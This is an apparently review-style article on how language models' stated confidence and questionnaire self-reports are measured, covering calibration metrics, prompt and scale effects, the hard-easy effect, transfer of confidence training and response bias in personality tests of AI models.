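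Dai and Wang calculate both quantities from confidence and correctness. Let H be the share of correct answers with confidence above some threshold and F the share of wrong answers above it. Their formula for d′ is

Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Their formula for meta-d′ is the same. If 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones are above the threshold, both come to 1.09 and the M-ratio is 1. It will be 1 for any data unless the two calculations use different thresholds, and even then d′ doesn't measure a separate ability to answer the questions.

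Cacioli withdrew some earlier M-ratio results because differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among correct answers or among wrong ones. Open questions don't involve a choice between two alternatives, so d′ and meta-d′ were both calculated from the same table of confidence and correctness.

Dai and Wang's figures point to the same problem. Dividing meta-d′ by the M-ratio recovers d′. On the 0–100 scale, this gives 2.00 for GPT-5.2 and 1.97 for Qwen3-30B, although their accuracies are 81% and 68%. In an unbiased two-way choice, those accuracies would give a d′ of about 1.76 and 0.94. The recovered d′ is between about 1.8 and 2.0 for every model on every scale from 0–5 to 0–100. The M-ratio is therefore roughly half of meta-d′, and on the 0–100 scale it ranks the six models in the same order as AUROC. It measures how well confidence separates right answers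 from wrong ones, with almost no correction for how accurate the model is.

The threshold doesn't mean the same thing on each scale, which makes that less useful for comparing them. Dai and Wang used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 is above 0.9, compared with 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale and 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale. A score of 90 out of 100, the most common for both Llama 4 models, therefore counts as low. Some of the 0–20 scale's apparent advantage may come from where its points fall relative to the threshold. AUROC would be safer because it needs no threshold.

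### Stated confidence against token probability

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang show that the answer can depend on how researchers measure token probability. For each of 20 combinations of model and dataset, they subtracted the ECE of the token scores from the ECE of the stated scores for the same answers, so a positive gap means the token scores are better calibrated.

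For example, suppose a model is right on 80% of its answers and its stated confidence averages 90%, which is 10 points too high. If its token scores match Kim and Kang's averages, they are 65 points too low after a bare question and 7 points too low after the prompt that produced the answers. Stated confidence looks much better than the token scores in the first case and slightly worse in the second, although the answers and stated scores are the same in both.

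The table shows how far various choices moved the ECE gap on average, and how often they reversed its sign.

| Change | Average movement of the gap | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From a bare question to the prompt that produced the answer | 0.287 | 8 of 20 |
| From a plain question to an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.175 | 4 of 20 |
| From lenient marking to exact matching, after a bare question | 0.181 | 3 of 15 |
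| From ten-bin ECE to another way of estimating it | at most 0.027 | at most 1 of 20 |

The average size of the gap after a bare question was 0.304. Putting the word "Answer:" at the end of the user's message rather than the start of the model's reply changed the gap by only 0.031.

Exact matching lowered accuracy by 11 points because it rejected some differently worded answers. For scores taken after a bare question, this brought accuracy closer to the token scores, which were usually too low, and further from the stated scores, which were too high. For scores taken after the prompt that produced the answers, both kinds were too high, so stricter marking increased their errors about equally and changed the gap between those errors by only 0.005.

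The prompt also changed how well token scores ranked the answers. Their average AUROC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that produced the answers, while stated confidence averaged 0.702 throughout. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give a short guess, and the request for a probability made almost no difference. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the prompt mattered much less for four of the five models, and it never changed which score had the higher AUROC.

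### Whether confidence responds to the answer

Getting the same score when the prompt changes isn't enough to show that the score is reliable, because a model that rates everything 95% would do the same. A good score should also change when the answer changes from right to wrong.

Kim and Kang tested this by giving models an answer and asking only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the datasets' reference answers received just 5.6 points more confidence than other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The correct answer scored higher in only 32% of pairs, the two tied in 46%, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. The models could recognise absurd answers, giving an average confidence of 18% to answers taken from unrelated questions. But when a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own answer almost as much confidence as the correct one.

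The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than whether a plausible answer was correct. On a trivia dataset that lists several accepted forms of each answer, models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed. The standard form was also much closer to what the models tended to write themselves.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned these ideas into three measures and applied them to ten kinds of confidence score in 11 models. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of a score across reworded prompts, averaged over questions. Stability is the same calculation across differently worded answers with the same meaning. For sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If D_between is the average difference in confidence between answers from the largest and smallest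 groups, and D_within the average difference inside the largest group, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ |D_between − D_within|

over N questions.

On four sets of factual questions, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 or 0.99 and a stability of 0.98 to 1.00, but a sensitivity of only 0.03 to 0.08. Sensitivity also depended little on correctness, averaging 0.089 when one group of answers was right and the other wrong, and 0.084 when both were right or both wrong. This fits Kim and Kang's results. Stated confidence in these models seems to depend much more on the question than on the particular answer.

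The robustness figures may overstate how stable confidence is across prompts. Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer the question, but not the later request for confidence. They also excluded rewordings that changed the meaning of the answer, which removed between 12% and 36% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. The models were probably least certain on those questions. Some cases were also far more extreme than the average. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a large Mistral model gave equivalent answers under ten wordings, but stated 100% confidence under five and 0% under the other five.

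A further test changed the request for confidence itself, using seven versions that varied the numerical scale, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or offered verbal labels. Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, which means that the average standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 8.7 points. With only two versions, a standard deviation of 8.7 would correspond to a gap of about 17 points between them. Some of the variation comes from converting labels to numbers. The top label, "almost certain", counted as 95%, so a model that chose it in one version and stated 100% in another would show a 5-point difference even if its confidence had not changed.

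### Correlation is not agreement

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) provides the best evidence that wording matters little. On 100 factual questions, Kale told GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to "rate" their confidence between 0 and 1 in one prompt and to "accompany" the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1 in another. The scores from the two prompts correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, or 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.90, so the two wordings clearly produced similar rankings of the questions.

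However, correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. For example, a model might rate the same five kinds of answer under two wordings, with perfectly calibrated scores under the first.

| Kind of answer | First wording | Second wording | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 85% | 95% | 85% |
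| 5 | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The correlation between scores under the two wordings is 1. But with a cutoff of 90%, a user accepts only the last kind under the first wording and the last three under the second. If all five kinds are equally common, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 15%. In invariance terms, the slopes are equal but the intercepts differ. Correlation also doesn't detect unequal slopes. It would still be 1 if every score under the second wording were 50 plus half the score under the first.

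The concordance correlation coefficient does take such differences into account. If the two sets of scores have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and an ordinary correlation r, it equals

2r·s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²).

In the example, both variances are 116 and the means differ by 10, so the coefficient is 232/332, or 0.70. The average difference in points is even easier to interpret and can be estimated with little data. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 questions give a standard error of 1 point for the average difference. Kale's sample was therefore probably large enough to detect a shift of 3 points, but Kale gives only the correlations.

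A high correlation between wordings doesn't show that either set of scores is well calibrated. In Kale's main experiment, allowing web searches raised ECE from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude, but barely changed the correlations. Kale attributes the increase to overconfidence, but some of GPT-5's scores must also have been too low. With search, GPT-5 was right on 91% of the questions, so its average confidence could be at most 9 points above its accuracy, and overconfidence alone could not have produced an ECE above 0.09.

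A low correlation can also be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass. They set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The number correlated at 0.13 with the labels and at −0.07 with the decision, while the labels and the decision correlated at 0.25. The formats were not interchangeable in the five small models tested. But most of the numbers were 90 or higher, and such a narrow range tends to lower correlations. If two wordings each produced a random mixture of 95s and 100s, their correlation would be near zero even though their scores never differed by more than 5 points.

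### What to hold fixed and report

Wording and scale need to be tested together because their effects can combine unpredictably. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting an answer as the model's own instead of the user's raised Llama 3.1 8B's confidence by 8 points with percentages and 24 points with verbal labels. For Gemma 3 27B, the increase was 32 points with percentages and 20 with labels. A correction based on percentages would therefore be too small for Llama's verbal labels and too large for Gemma's.

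To compare two models, an evaluator should therefore use the same complete prompt for both, then repeat the comparison with several other prompts. If model A is more confident than model B under one wording and less confident under another, neither is more confident in general. To set a confidence cutoff, an evaluator should test the exact prompt that users will rely on.

Kim and Kang offer a checklist for reporting comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. The table combines the checklist's main items with others based on the results on scales and wording.

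| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt and output settings that produced the answer | A new prompt can change both the answer and its scores. |
| The exact request for confidence, including endpoints, labels and the conversion to probabilities | The same converted score can come from different habits on different scales. |
| Which answer the model rated, its exact wording and whose answer it appeared to be | Each of these can change stated confidence. |
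| For token scores, the full text before the answer and the way of combining token probabilities | The preceding text can reverse which score looks better. |
| The marking rule and the answer format | Stricter marking lowers accuracy and can change the sign of a gap in ECE. |
| How often each raw score occurred | An average hides heavy use of two or three values. |
| ECE with its binning method, and AUROC | Calibration and ranking can favour different scores. |
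| For two versions of a prompt, the average difference in score and the accuracy above the cutoff, with confidence intervals | A correlation reveals neither. |

Kim and Kang also advise calling one kind of score better only where the confidence intervals support it. They found that a calibration correction fitted to token scores under one prompt did not work under another, so a team that changes its prompt should refit any correction. To check an old cutoff, the team can have the model rate the same sample of answers with both prompts, then compare the error rates among the answers that pass the cutoff under each.

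## Pooling confidence across subjects and difficulty levels

A correction can fail when the questions change, even if the prompt stays the same. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. (Weighting the results for the separate sets by size gives averages of 81% and 72%, the same 9-point gap.) Few of the sets resemble that average. The table gives the means over the 11 models.

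| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |

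The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Subtracting 9 points from every score would remove the average overconfidence but leave the models 21 points underconfident on SAT-EN and 16 points overconfident on LSAT-AR.

How hard a question set is depends on the model. Four models got 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles right, and none of them was more than 5 points overconfident. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and were 26 to 55 points overconfident. These results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the analysis dropped any puzzle to which at least one model gave no usable reply.

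The six sets differ in more than difficulty. HaluEval's "accuracy" is just the share of supplied answers that are true, and the prompt presented each one as the model's own earlier answer, which tends to raise confidence. A cleaner test would vary only the difficulty.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval for this purpose. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing its subject.

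The true probability comes from US life tables, which list the chance q_i of dying at each age i for people who reach it. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of living to age i is

S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_(a+1)) … (1 − q_(i−1)),

and the chance that a guess of k is within r years is the sum of S_i × q_i over ages k − r to k + r. Suppose, for example, that someone has reached 100 and that the chances of dying at 100, 101 and 102 are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40. A guess of 101 is then within a year of the truth with probability 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.77.

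With a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two margins, but confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the true probability for the best possible guess, then regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. The slope is 0 if a model guesses well and its confidence follows the true probability, and 1 if its confidence stays the same however hard the question is.

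The slope averaged 0.168 for the five models classed as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six classed as chat models. This means that when the chance of success fell by 10 points, confidence fell by about 8 points in the reasoning models and 3 in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its average confidence of about 80% hardly responded to the margin. The two groups overlap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, lower than the 0.327 of Claude Sonnet 4, classed as a reasoning model.

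Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from GPT-o3. Among replies with no such evidence, the average slopes were almost unchanged, at 0.197 and 0.728. But this subset includes only 35 to 45 replies from each of these three models, and GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are better evidence because these models almost never used exact table values. Their slopes in this subset were 0.177 and 0.264, well below those of most chat models.

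LifeEval may also make it unusually easy for models to adjust their confidence, because the prompt includes the margin. On most questions, a model has to judge the difficulty itself. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the very hardest tasks, but on the rest, their difficulty ratings were barely related to their success.

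### The dispute over the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known about the hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s and have argued for decades about whether it reflects a bias in judgement. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they analysed it. They explained this with a model in which people report a true judgement plus random error.

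Suppose, for example, that a model correctly judges that each of its answers has a 55%, 75% or 95% chance of being right, but its reports are noisy. When it judges the chance to be 55% or 95%, it reports 75% one time in five. When it judges the chance to be 75%, it reports 55% one time in five and 95% one time in five.

On an easy set where every answer has a 95% chance of being right, average confidence is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%, so the model looks underconfident. On a hard set where every answer has a 55% chance, average confidence is 59%, so the model looks overconfident. The model turns judgements into scores in the same way in both sets, so measurement invariance holds. The hard-easy effect appears because errors at the ends of the scale can only move scores towards the middle.

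The reversal that Erev and colleagues describe appears when the three kinds of answer are equally common. Answers with a true 95% chance of being right get an average score of 91%, which looks like underconfidence. But answers scored 95% are right only 91% of the time, which looks like overconfidence.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identify a second source of the hard-easy effect. Researchers usually measure difficulty by accuracy, which they also subtract from average confidence to calculate overconfidence. If several sets of questions all have a true accuracy and an average confidence of 75%, a set where respondents happen to get 70% right will look both harder and overconfident, while one where they get 80% right will look easier and underconfident. In their data on people, the effect almost disappeared after they corrected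 for this and for errors at the ends of the confidence scale.

They also argue that researchers often choose misleading questions. They reviewed 130 samples of two-choice general knowledge questions. Average confidence was 73% whether researchers had selected the questions or drawn them at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of large German cities. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones.

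Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had objected that people seem less overconfident on randomly sampled questions only because those questions are easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared samples with the same accuracy, 65% on average. Overconfidence was still 10 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones, so difficulty explains only part of the difference. Makers of AI benchmarks often select questions that models get wrong, so a model may be much more overconfident on these benchmarks than on the questions its users ask.

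Harvey (1997) objects that proponents of the noise explanation use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some merit, because noise can explain why average confidence moves towards the middle of the scale, but not a general tendency to give high scores.

### What known probabilities can settle

LifeEval rules out some of these explanations. Its true probabilities come from life tables instead of counts of right and wrong answers, so luck can't make a question look hard and the model look overconfident at the same time. It uses the same ages and margins throughout, which leaves little room for trick questions. The hard-easy effect in LifeEval is therefore real, meaning the models' scores did not follow the probabilities closely enough.

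But LifeEval doesn't show why. One possibility is noise. If 56% of replies gave the exact probability and the other 44% ignored the margin and averaged 66%, average confidence would be 34% at the hardest level and 81% at the easiest, almost exactly as observed. The averages would be the same if the models judged the probability correctly but moved every score 44% of the way towards 66%. The models might also misjudge the probabilities and report those judgements faithfully. None of these explanations requires a model to use the scale differently for hard and easy questions, so the effect isn't evidence against measurement invariance.

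The difference between the first two matters to users because it determines whether they can correct the scores without other information. If a model moves every score towards 66% by the same rule, each score still corresponds to one true probability, so predictive invariance holds and a single correction works at every level of difficulty. If the model sometimes ignores the margin, a score of 66% may mean a 10% chance on one question and a 92% chance on another, and no correction based on the score alone can fix both.

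Under a fixed rule of the second kind, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability would be 1. It averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. A single correction might therefore work well for the reasoning models within LifeEval, but for the chat models it would leave most of the variation in true probability unexplained. Repeated runs would show how much of the unexplained variation is random, but all the models except GPT-o3 ran at temperature zero.

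### The same score in different subjects

Outside LifeEval, nobody knows the true probability of each answer, but some models give such uniform confidence scores that subjects are still easy to compare. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average confidence of 99.5% on both the ARC science questions and TriviaQA's open trivia questions. It was wrong on 12% of the ARC questions and 43% of the TriviaQA questions, although strict marking of free-text answers may account for some of the gap.

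The paper's broader claim, that weaker models are more overconfident, is much less secure. It depends heavily on Kimi K2, which got only 6.6% on a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would give about 25%. That suggests a fault in the parsing or marking. The paper also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence averaged 86 with a standard deviation of 41, but scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported standard deviation is impossible for the same reason.

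Other studies also find that calibration depends on the task. *BAS* (2026) reports near-zero ECE for large models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but severe overconfidence in harder settings. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that answers with low stated uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time and that accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. This doesn't establish that the same scores would be as reliable on other material.

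Phrases such as "fairly certain" have the same problem. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, let seven models express confidence in their own words on seven datasets, then calculated the accuracy of the answers that contained each phrase. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times on one set of yes-or-no questions and was right in 20 of those cases, so the phrase corresponded to 65% accuracy on that set.

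They then used each phrase's accuracy on one set of questions to predict its accuracy on another. Within a dataset, the average ECE of these predictions was 0.08. Between datasets, it was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for confidence that the models stated as a number. The stated numbers were not adjusted using earlier answers, so the low error within a dataset doesn't show that words work better than numbers.

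Much of this instability probably comes from differences in the model's overall accuracy, which by Bayes' rule change how reliable a phrase is even if the model uses it in the same way. Consistent with this, the accuracy of phrases had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset.

Changes in the order of the phrases are harder to explain by differences in overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a fall in overall accuracy should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor for every phrase, so their order of reliability should stay the same. But the rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21, and no model exceeded 0.37. Liu and colleagues included phrases with as few as 10 uses, and such small samples would lower the correlation, but the average was still 0.21 when they required at least 100 uses. The models therefore probably use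 some phrases differently in different subjects, so a table converting phrases to percentages needs checking in each subject.

### Whether confidence training carries over

If calibration differs between subjects, developers could try to train a model to state well-calibrated confidence in all of them. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested how far such training carries over in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025). They sampled several answers to each training question from GPT-4.1 mini and measured how often the most common one appeared. They used this frequency to estimate the chance that the answer was right, then trained the model to state that number. The training questions covered academic subjects, school maths and trivia.

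They tested the result on three sets from other domains. The table also includes a version trained on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. All the figures are ECEs for ordinary stated confidence.

| Test set | Before training | Trained to state a number | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
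| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Training models to state their confidence as a number improved calibration in medicine and law. On TruthfulQA, ECE rose, though not significantly, while AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests, so better accuracy can't explain the gains.

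Training on one confidence task did not reliably help with the other. Training to compare questions improved ECE only in law and did not raise AUROC on any of the three sets. Training to state confidence as a number did little to improve comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines instead of using one internal signal for both.

That conclusion may be too strong. Before training, most of the model's scores were 85, 90 or 95. Training may have taught it to express an existing signal in finer steps, which would break ties and raise AUROC without changing the signal. Comparisons don't use numeric scores, so this wouldn't improve them. The result still shows that good performance in one format is poor evidence of good performance in another.

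*Confidence is Not Universal*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about subjects. It divides tasks into those that depend on reasoning and those that depend on finding or copying information. Confidence training carried over between tasks within each family, but it made calibration and accuracy worse across families. It carried over between families when the training separated uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence is.

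The two findings may be compatible. Steyvers and colleagues trained on a mixture of three domains, and none of their test sets consists mainly of copying information from a long text. Their medical and legal questions may therefore be of a kind that the training covered. When they trained the model to compare questions from only one domain, it improved little or not at all in the others, which also suggests that the mixture matters.

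Results are also mixed for methods that use a separate component to predict correctness. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained such a component on maths and got an AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions, against 0.624 to 0.667 for three alternatives. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found no stable gain when it moved predictors based on a model's activations between factual recall, logic and maths. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that gains from such predictors on maths did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. A developer who adds a new subject should therefore test calibration on it, even if training worked well in several others.

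### Finding miscalibrated regions without subject labels

Testing each subject separately can still miss groups of badly calibrated answers that don't match any label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method searches for such groups directly.

For each answer i, it takes the residual r_i, which is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, minus the confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence has a residual of −0.9, and a right one 0.1. A single residual says little, so the method averages over similar inputs:

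δ(x) = Σ_i K(x, x_i) r_i / Σ_i K(x, x_i).

The weight K is close to 1 for inputs near x and close to 0 for distant ones. If three neighbours have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and residuals of −0.9, 0.1 and −0.9, then δ is −1.3/2 = −0.65, which indicates severe overconfidence around x.

The result depends on which inputs count as near each other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to rearrange the model's internal representations of the inputs so that the average of δ² is as large as possible. This separates overconfident inputs from underconfident ones, because mixing them would bring δ close to zero. Without a constraint, the network could isolate every input, and chance variation would look like a pattern. The training therefore penalises inputs with too few neighbours, and the final test uses answers held out from training.

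In an artificial dataset with three hidden groups, the method's estimates of error correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. In HH-RLHF, one of the real datasets, the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer, and the examples are labelled "helpful" or "harmless". For Qwen3 8B, the method found regions with errors in opposite directions that were much larger than those labels revealed.

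The regions were also useful for correcting confidence. Standard corrections, which adjust equal scores equally, improved calibration overall but often made it worse where it had been good. A correction based on δ reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere.

A researcher could apply the formula to stated confidence instead of the base models' option probabilities that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used, but the result would need careful interpretation. For a model that gives almost every answer 99%, δ is just local accuracy minus 0.99, so the method would only find hard questions. The method also needs a lot of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's datasets had about 12,000 to 193,000 examples, far more than most studies of stated confidence collect.

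## Comparing questionnaire answers from AI models

Researchers need to know which answers are right to draw a calibration curve. There is no answer key for a questionnaire statement such as "I am extraverted", which a person or a model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers still give such questionnaires to language models and compare the scores. They do this to describe how assistants differ, to look for risky tendencies or to use models in place of people in surveys.

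The same definition of measurement invariance applies to questionnaires, with X as the rating, W as the trait and V as the model. Unlike confidence scores, these ratings can't be checked against accuracy. The evidence has to come from the structure of the answers (whether items about the same trait rise and fall together) and from behaviour (whether a model that rates itself as cautious acts cautiously).

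### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared the models' answers with those of about a million people. Such questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. Researchers flip these ratings before averaging, so a 4 out of 5 becomes a 2.

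The models tended to agree with both regular and reverse-keyed items. The study measured this by subtracting the average flipped rating on reverse-keyed items from the average rating on the others. People average close to 0 on this measure, and a respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not significantly unusual.

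Average scores can completely hide a model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A model that gives a 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" has an extraversion score of 3 once the second answer is reverse-scored. Sühr and colleagues point out in *Position* that human averages on one Big Five questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look ordinary for a person. Screening for fixed responding catches a model that gives every item the same rating, but not one with a weaker tendency to agree.

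In a second experiment, each language model filled in a 60-item questionnaire 100 times, imitating a different persona each time, because its answers barely varied without personas. When people answer the questionnaire, the items fall into five groups, one for each trait. None of the language models' answers showed this pattern, and a five-factor model fitted them badly, with a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58. The researchers therefore stopped at the configural stage and did not test slopes or intercepts. The low CFIs call for some caution, because 100 questionnaires are few for 60 items and the CFI for people's answers was only 0.71. But the fit for people became roughly acceptable once the five-factor model allowed for narrower sub-traits and a general tendency to agree, whereas the software could not find a solution for that version with the language models' answers.

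### How a failing scale can look reliable

The same answers did well on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. For k items with an average correlation of r̄ after flipping, its standardised form is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

Researchers usually accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more. Llama 2 reached 0.94 when its earlier answers were in its context, but a statistical model with one factor per trait fit poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.49.

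Cronbach's alpha can be high even when a scale measures more than one thing, because it depends on the average correlation between items and not on the pattern of correlations. Suppose 12 items form two sets of six, with correlations of 0.7 within each set and 0 between them. The average correlation is 0.32 and alpha is 0.85, even though the two sets are unrelated.

Alpha can also be high because of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write respondent i's rating of item j as

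x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the bias and ε noise. The key k_j is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Now suppose that all models have the same trait level and that bias and noise both have a variance of 1. Ten ordinary items then correlate at 0.5 and have an alpha of 0.91, although they reveal nothing about the trait. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out of the total score and alpha drops to −1.1.

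The equation also gives a test of whether trait or bias varies more across respondents. Before reverse-keyed answers are flipped, a trait moves the average ratings of ordinary and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. For the Big Five, the correlations between these averages ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from 0.61 to 0.81 among 56 language models. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

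The correlations stayed positive after excluding the five models that gave every item the same rating. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones but more biased than the average person. The models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint, so the models do not seem to simply share one strong personality, which would leave little variation except bias. A strong shared personality should put the estimates well away from the midpoint.

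*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation between 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. Bias may contribute to this result, and so could a style of self-description that training instils more strongly in some models than in others.

The test would work for stated confidence too. Suppose a model gives an answer a 90% chance of being right and, in a separate prompt, a 40% chance of being wrong. The two numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%. Half the excess, 15 points, is a bias towards high numbers, and subtracting it from 90% leaves a confidence of 75%. A model that replied 90% and 10% would pass the test even if its answers were right much less than 90% of the time.

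### A questionnaire written for language models

The problem may be that the questionnaires ask models about human traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items written about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 were scenarios with four options. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

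An exploratory factor analysis of the direct statements in the first 15 runs produced five factors and kept 100 items. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor. The slopes in the other 15 runs were almost the same, with a Tucker congruence (the cosine similarity between two sets of slopes) of at least 0.957. But the confirmatory model fit poorly, with a CFI of only 0.528, and a more flexible version reached only 0.646. Contreras relies on the congruence instead, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so it mainly shows that these models answer consistently. In a harder test that left out one developer at a time, four of the factors changed little, but verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's models. The scenario results are more worrying, because the scenarios covered the same tendencies as the direct statements but ranked the models in an unrelated order, with an average correlation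 of −0.07.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests. Three AI judges rated all the replies for the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
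| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings limited the values in the first column, but only to a maximum of between 0.55 and 0.78. With 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise. The 95% interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average across traits is more informative because its interval ends at 0.18, which rules out even a moderate relationship overall. The models' self-ratings failed most clearly on guardedness, since people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

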